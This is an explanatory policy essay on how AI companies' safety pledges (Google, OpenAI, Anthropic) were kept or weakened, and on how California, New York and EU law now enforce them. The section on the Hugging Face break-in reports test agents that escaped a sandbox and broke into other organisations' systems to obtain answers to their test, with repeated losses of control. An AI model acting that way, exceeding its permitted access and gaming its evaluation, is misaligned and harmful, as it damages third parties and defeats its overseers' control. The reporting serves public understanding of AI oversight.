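The audits could show more than the scorecards do, because an auditor with access to a company can check its conduct as well as its publications. How much the public learns will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether the companies publish the findings. In December several of the same companies also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that LaCasse (2026) describes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, all of which had signed the White House commitments in 2023.

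## What happened when company promises became costly

It is too early to know whether companies will keep their autumn 2026 pledges once doing so becomes expensive. Several older promises have already become expensive to keep. Google had promised not to build weapons, OpenAI to set aside computing power for safety research, and Anthropic to stop developing models that it could not make safe.

Histories like these can show how companies weaken or drop a promise, including who changes the wording, what reason they give and whether anyone can stop them, but not how often this happens. Journalists write more about broken promises than kept ones, which give them little to report. The cases also come from a few companies that copy each other's policies and face the same competitors, so five of them are weaker evidence than five unrelated cases would be.

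### Google's ban on weapons

In June 2018, after staff protested against the military project Maven, Google published AI principles. They listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The list was unusually definite for a statement of principles, because building a weapon would clearly break it.

The ban may have cost Google money at first. That October the company dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also said that it lacked some required government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

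Pressure on Google grew as rivals sold AI to the armed forces and American politicians came to see AI as a contest with China. In February 2025 Google deleted its entire list of AI uses it had pledged not to pursue, which included weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but a weapons project could meet those conditions.

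Some employees and human rights groups objected to Google's new policy, but they had no way to stop it. People who think democracies need better weapons may well prefer it. Anyone who had joined Google because of the old policy had relied on a promise that the company could withdraw at any time.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to that date, to be used over four years. Product teams needed the same chips, so computing time spent on safety research could not go to products.

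The promise was smaller than it sounded because it was worded as a share of the chips the company already had. If a company with 100,000 chips promises a team 20 per cent of them and has a million chips two years later, it still owes the team only 20,000, or 2 per cent of its new total.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised 20 per cent of computing power and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

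The company did not publish figures that could have settled the dispute. It never had to withdraw the promise, because the team that could have claimed the chips no longer existed. Outsiders know about the dispute mainly because people who had worked on the project talked about it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Among company promises that changed, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, has the most detailed record. The original version (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models of the time needed level 2 safeguards. A model that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, would need the stricter level 3 safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it could not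 put the required safeguards in place in time.

The policy was meant to let Anthropic stop before a model became dangerous. Anthropic would test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure that combines processing power and better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to give warning while the model was still a sixfold increase away from the dangerous level. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

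#### The escape clause

The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", but only in consultation with governments. One example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and a footnote stated that catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk.

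The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote now let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also have to make the case for regulation to the US government. From then on, the pledge to pause depended on what competitors did. Many people still took it to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

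Anthropic also relaxed smaller rules after finding them hard to keep. Its log of changes records that one round of tests in the policy's first year finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). In the new version, the company extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. The reason is sensible, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting a delay that nobody outside would have noticed. But the company itself broke the rule, judged the breach harmless and rewrote the rule.

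#### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omits the general pledge to pause. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | A duty to delay only in two situations, both defined by competitors' progress |
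| Safeguards against theft by the most capable states | Required at a later level | Recommended to the industry |
| Future plans | Safeguards set by level | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Mostly about individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models |

Anthropic's rules on biological weapons show the division between what it promises and what it recommends. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those of level 3. It recommends that developers also be able to resist thieves with the resources of a state, but does not promise to meet that standard alone. The company is therefore telling the public that some future models will need more protection than it has promised.

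Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, while slower laboratory trials were out of date by the time they finished. Second, the US government had shown little interest in regulating AI safety. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, since RAND Corporation experts had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

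The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the same as in the two-developer game, but the policy adds that a careful company that pauses and falls behind also loses its ability to do safety research and influence others. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the pledge before it had to make the choice, because it expected to face it.

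#### Whether honesty was worth the broken pledge

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later supported it. They argue that Anthropic had three options if it could not make a model safe in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own model added little to the existing danger. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third option because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to be honest about limits than to keep a pledge it would not follow.

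They also accept Anthropic's point that the old policy discouraged candour. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means an expensive pause, a company has a reason not to admit it.

Critics reply that people will now have less reason to believe such promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index called such changes "moving the goalposts" and said they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. A pledge to pause is supposed to reassure people about a moment when pausing will be expensive, so it offers little reassurance if the company can cancel it as that moment approaches. Williams and Freund partly agree, acknowledging that deploying a model in breach of a pledge would have caused a scandal and perhaps drawn in regulators, whereas a Risk Report admitting to a high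 level of risk probably won't.

They also notice a change that weakens the collective-action argument. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If two equally matched developers both adopted the old policy, they would begin with strong safeguards and neither would have a reason to abandon them. If both adopted the new policy, each would begin with weaker safeguards and wait for strong evidence that the other had done better. Anthropic's reasoning justifies making the pledge conditional, which it already was, but it doesn't obviously justify starting with weaker safeguards.

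The honesty argument is right that the old pledge had become misleading. But Anthropic could have been honest and still promised more. Williams and Freund suggest, for example, a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. Neither would have required it to fall far behind its competitors.

#### The first test of the new policy

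Anthropic revised version 3 four times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff, because some of the material was too sensitive to share that widely.

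The company had the most trouble with its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.2 set one threshold at a model able to do the work of a junior remote researcher, and a higher one at a dramatic acceleration of progress. Version 3 kept only something close to the higher one. It requires that the pace of progress double and that the use of AI in research plausibly account for much of the increase. If AI would normally improve ninefold in a year on some measure, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement, because two years of progress (9 × 9) would fit into one. Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes.

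Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced what happened next through the documents for Anthropic's stock market flotation. In its August Risk Report, the company had estimated that progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. It thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

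The old policy would have required stricter safeguards for a model at about this level, and a pause if they were not ready. The new policy requires Anthropic to pursue goals from its Roadmap, such as recording all critical AI development and searching the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic must also get an outside review if it heavily redacts a report on a model that crosses the threshold, but it said that its newest released model had not crossed it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, decides how to interpret the review rule.

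This episode partly supports the argument about candour, since Anthropic admitted to crossing a threshold once doing so no longer meant a pause. But the policy change may not be the only reason for the admission, because Anthropic's models had also improved and a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. METR's access to the unredacted report also improves monitoring. The policy now lets outsiders see more of the danger but gives them less to hold the company to.

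The Roadmap has a similar weakness. In April Anthropic reported that it had met a goal of *launching* ambitious security projects, which is little evidence that they worked. A later result is more impressive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October, ahead of a January 2027 deadline, the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. It compared the system with the efforts of outsiders it paid rewards. In both cases Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it.

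### The wider retreat

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Some of these changes came before version 3.0. In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its framework to say that its safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection. Both companies gave essentially the same reason as Anthropic.

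Anthropic had put its own exception for careless rivals in a footnote by October 2024. We can't tell whether the others copied it or faced the same problem. Such conditions are harder to satisfy when every company has them, because each can point to the others. Williams and Freund worry that companies will now cite version 3.0 to justify weakening their commitments further, without adding anything like its Risk Reports.

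OpenAI and Meta also loosened their bans on military work. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase but kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons. It said it wanted to make its rules clearer and to allow some national security work, such as cyber defence. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies had once broadly prohibited such work but that this had changed.

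In each case the company decided alone, and customers and staff who disagreed could only complain or leave. This suggests that nobody else could enforce the promises. The changes are poor evidence that companies became less careful, since people disagree about whether helping a democratic country's army is wrong.

### Promises kept at a cost

Anthropic did apply the stricter level 3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it was not sure that the model had crossed the threshold for them. The safeguards included extra protection against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, which are programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. The company says the policy led it to develop better classifiers. This is plausible, because the staff who needed them could point to a written requirement.

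Even so, Anthropic had loosened the requirements shortly beforehand. In its 2023 policy, it promised to define the tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, although it did name some of the more advanced capabilities that would need stronger safeguards. Eight days before the release, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what level 3 security had to prevent. It said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal a model. This may be correct, but outsiders have little reason to be impressed that a company met a standard it had changed a week earlier.

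Anthropic kept its promise and later wrote that it had introduced these safeguards at reasonable cost. It dropped the pledge to pause when it expected the next safeguards to be far more expensive.

#### The Pentagon's terms

A dispute with the US government was much more costly. The Pentagon already used Claude and wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, three days after Anthropic published version 3.0, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic went to court.

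Government officials complained that Anthropic, a private company, was trying to dictate policy to the armed forces. Others thought it had already conceded too much. Anthropic supported most military uses of its models, and it objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was not reliable enough, so it could accept them later if the technology became more reliable.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, a very large customer, and continue to develop its models at full speed. The refusal also brought some commercial benefit, as its chatbot went to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend. A pause in training would have risked letting competitors get ahead, with no such benefit.

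#### Pausing without a pledge

Anthropic has since slowed down without any rule that clearly required it. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended its record by listing costly decisions, including holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. In November 2026 he disclosed that the company had delayed the next model's initial training by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more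 capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

These decisions count against the view that companies never give up anything unless they face a penalty, but they are hard to check because outsiders don't know when Anthropic originally planned to start training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, is only partly persuaded. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has no choice. He also considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate" for the systems it is trying to build.

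A voluntary delay can do as much good as a promised one while it lasts, but competitors and governments can't count on it when they plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but it also contains a new promise that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe AI could be built safely. Under the current policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether that point had come.

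## How the law has begun to enforce safety promises

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that break their own published safety frameworks. Each company still writes its framework and may revise it, as several have done, but it has to follow the version in force. The European Union turned some of the principles in its 2019 ethics guidelines into legal requirements. American officials have also begun to use much older laws against deception, which apply if a company falsely claims to be careful.

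### California makes companies follow their frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards that apply beyond them, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

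The law sets no minimum standard for the contents of a company's safety framework. Suppose company A writes, "Two outside experts will review our biological weapons tests before we release any model", and company B writes, "We will consider outside review where appropriate". If both release a model without consulting outside experts, A has broken the law and B almost certainly hasn't. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that expects to break one of its own rules can usually remove the rule first.

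Monitoring is the weakest part of the scheme because no inspectors visit the companies. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and, normally every three months, confidential summaries of any risk assessments that companies make of their internal use of models. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the state's Attorney General, and the law forbids the company to retaliate. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty when a company appears to have broken its framework. A court then decides the case, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

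Earlier drafts of the bill were tougher. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions made to opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic supported the bill, while the industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it.

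The argument for trusting companies this far is that they have most of the technical knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check it and learn enough to write better laws later. The state still has to build much of the system for checking. From January 2027, officials will publish anonymised yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

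#### The first alleged breaches

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. The framework's wording was arguably ambiguous, but the group answered that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model (Fortune, 2026). The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

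In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law at least three times that year. In a framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents for the next three major releases. OpenAI had assessed those models under an older internal framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

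Because the duty is specific, anyone can check for the missing tiers. But OpenAI might argue that its older assessments are equivalent, and the Midas Project can't ask a court to decide. No lawsuit seeking penalties under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December 2026.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but is stricter in places. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)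 finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### From the EU's guidelines to the AI Act

The "red lines" were removed from the EU expert group's guidelines during drafting, but the final 2019 version listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it said it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from those guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. High-risk systems include programs that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

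| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main counterpart in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Suitable accuracy, reliability and cybersecurity throughout the system's life |
| Privacy and data governance | Checks of training data for gaps and likely bias |
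| Transparency | Instructions that explain the system's accuracy and limits |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The data checks and, for some users, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Records, quality management and an assessment before sale |

The wording on human oversight, for example, became much more definite. Under the Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system to identify people remotely, such as by their faces, may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, and an inspector can check for both confirmations. Some police and border work is exempt from this rule.

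The Act gives environmental well-being much weaker protection. It requires companies to document the energy used by general-purpose models, but it doesn't limit that energy use or give anyone a way to challenge it. The expert group had listed environmental well-being alongside its other requirements, so including a principle in a guideline did not guarantee that it would become law.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for hiring and credit programs were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported that others will not apply until 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that were not ready. Punishing companies for missing unfinished standards would be unfair, but the delay means that rejected job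 applicants can't yet rely on the new duties. Older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

#### Powers over general-purpose models

The EU has moved faster on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had duties including keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test the models, protect them from theft, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

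On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model and require a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if a company refuses to provide information or gives a misleading answer.

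The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. His firm represents providers in the EU, so he saw it from their side. The office now expected providers to have worked out whether the rules on systemic risk covered their models, written their documentation, and either signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

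The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Its capacity is less certain, because although the Commission put its staff at more than 125 in 2025, many of them worked on research, innovation or other policy rather than supervising models. The Commission appears not to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, so the lack of fines isn't yet evidence that the EU will be lenient.

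### Safety claims as statements that can be false

The third kind of enforcement needs no AI-specific law. If a restaurant advertises that it inspects its kitchen every day but does so only once a year, the authorities can act against the advertisement even if no law requires daily inspections. California has applied this reasoning to OpenAI after an accident during testing.

#### The break-in at Hugging Face

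In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and put the models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how AI agents built on two models, one of them unreleased, escaped the sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to their test.

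According to California, about 700 agents took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customers' models, datasets or applications. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

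SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but a state official told a hearing in August that the attack did not meet the threshold. The law defines four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the attack may have met some of these conditions, but find it far less clear that it met all of them. The laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition.

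This gap was partly deliberate. To satisfy opponents, California's legislators had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. The emergency office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a reasonable aim, but an attack by hundreds of escaped agents is the kind of warning a government would want before anyone dies. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but now asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

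The public instead learned the details from the two companies and from outside investigators whom OpenAI admitted voluntarily. The investigators' work was valuable, but OpenAI had chosen which questions they would examine. Mission Local reported that they could review only 18 days of activity. They had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53, on its first page. No court has ruled on the allegations.

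The deception claim concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that the testing environment was flawed, that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If a court agrees that the assurances were misleading, OpenAI will have broken the law by making them.

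California would still have a public nuisance case if OpenAI had never said anything about safety, because public nuisance covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

The complaint also alleges intrusions involving a software repository, a German website and the Wikimedia Foundation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), which says agents reached employee records at some organisations. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

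How damaging the gap between 80 and 27 is depends on what OpenAI counted. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden web page and one that copied personal records might both count as a loss of control, and a company could reasonably publicise only the latter. But if the unpublished incidents included serious ones, they would support the claim that OpenAI misled people. The state says it can't tell whether they did, because the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

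OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed intrusions by their own models, but that bears much more on whether California is treating OpenAI fairly than on whether OpenAI's statements were true.

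*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's charge that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation. California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A court order could matter more than the money because it could impose duties on OpenAI's testing that SB 53 does not.

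#### Other deception cases

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging, among other things, that the company had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot has caused.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring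 significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The inquiry does not itself establish that any company deceived anyone.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct, then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted an order about privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. A similar order could turn a general assurance about AI safety into a detailed duty, with a very large penalty for breaching it.

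An awkward side effect of deception law is that a company can reduce its risk by promising less. OpenAI's competitors might conclude from California's suit that they should stop describing their monitoring as robust. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but they can still write one that promises little.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

The compliance inequality shows roughly which of these laws could change the decision of a company that cares only about money. Suppose the company has a turnover of 20 billion a year. Running a set of safety tests properly would cost it 50 million, mostly because of a delayed release, and the improvement to its reputation would be worth 10 million. The expected penalty for not running them properly would then have to be at least 40 million to make up the difference. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity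 a dollar equals a euro.

| Law | Maximum penalty | What would cover the 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 40 violations, all caught and punished in full |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 14 violations, all caught and punished in full |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover, here 600 million | A chance of about 1 in 15 of one maximum fine |
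| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation by each defendant | 16,000 violations, all caught and punished in full |

Only the AI Act could clearly change this company's choice through a single fine. California's two laws are harder to compare because the total penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. The total was based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. Penalties of $2,500 per violation could become a serious threat to OpenAI if a court counted each misleading communication to a customer, but they would be trivial if it counted only a handful of public statements.

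SB 53's penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is always less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. That is still enough to enforce duties that cost little to meet. Assigning a model to four risk tiers might take a few employees several weeks, and a reasonable chance of a $1 million fine would make that worthwhile. But the fine would do very little to enforce a promise to delay an important model for two months.

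Courts and regulators often impose less than the maximum penalty, so fines put less pressure on companies than the maximums suggest. But a company may also lose customers if a court rules that it broke its own safety rules, and an order to withdraw a model from the European market would probably hurt it more than most fines.

### A binding law that few employers visibly follow

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which regulates hiring algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose staff must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law is a good test of the approach favored by critics who want binding rules with audits and fines.

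In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 (4.6 per cent) had posted an audit report and 13 (3.3 per cent) a notice about the tool.

These figures are not compliance rates, because some of the employers may have used no such tool or decided that the law did not cover theirs. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. For example, a company might let a program rank 500 applicants, have a manager glance at the top 20, and conclude that the manager made the decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

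Official enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The lack of checks seems to be a bigger problem than the size of the fines. An employer can owe up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. If an audit cost $20,000, the fines could reach that amount after 14 days (500 + 13 × 1,500 = 20,000). But an employer that expects nobody to check has no reason to weigh the fines against the cost of an audit.

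New York's experience suggests that writing a principle into law is not enough if companies decide whether the law applies to them and officials wait for complaints from applicants who rarely know what software rejected them. SB 53 has a similar weakness because it relies heavily on companies to report their own incidents. The AI Office has much stronger powers to investigate, but it needs enough staff to use them.

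### Whether principles hastened or delayed these laws

In both California and the EU, legislators built on earlier voluntary rules. In SB 53's opening findings, the California legislature states that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The legislature could therefore require what companies already knew how to do. The Commission similarly presented its requirements as ones many careful companies already met. This is fairly good evidence that guidelines and frameworks made the laws easier to write, and probably easier to pass.

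AI companies' voluntary safety promises may have lowered California legislators' ambitions. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53 passed a year later without either. Its requirement that large developers publish a safety framework was close to what Anthropic and its competitors had already promised, and a law that mostly requires existing practice meets less resistance.

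SB 1047's history gives less support to the claim that principles delay law. Eight members of Congress from California called the dangers the bill addressed "hypothetical", and some technology executives dismissed them as science fiction. Both groups argued that the danger was not real, rather than that companies' voluntary rules were already dealing with it. Two of the members, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna thought the federal government should regulate AI instead.

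Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in vindicating his bill. Nobody can know how well the state would have enforced it.

The EU's AI law came into force about five years after its guidelines. In the United States, AI companies made voluntary commitments in 2023, but there is still no comprehensive federal law on AI. However, European governments were already much more willing to regulate technology, as their data protection law shows, and this may explain the difference better than anything in the guidelines or the commitments.
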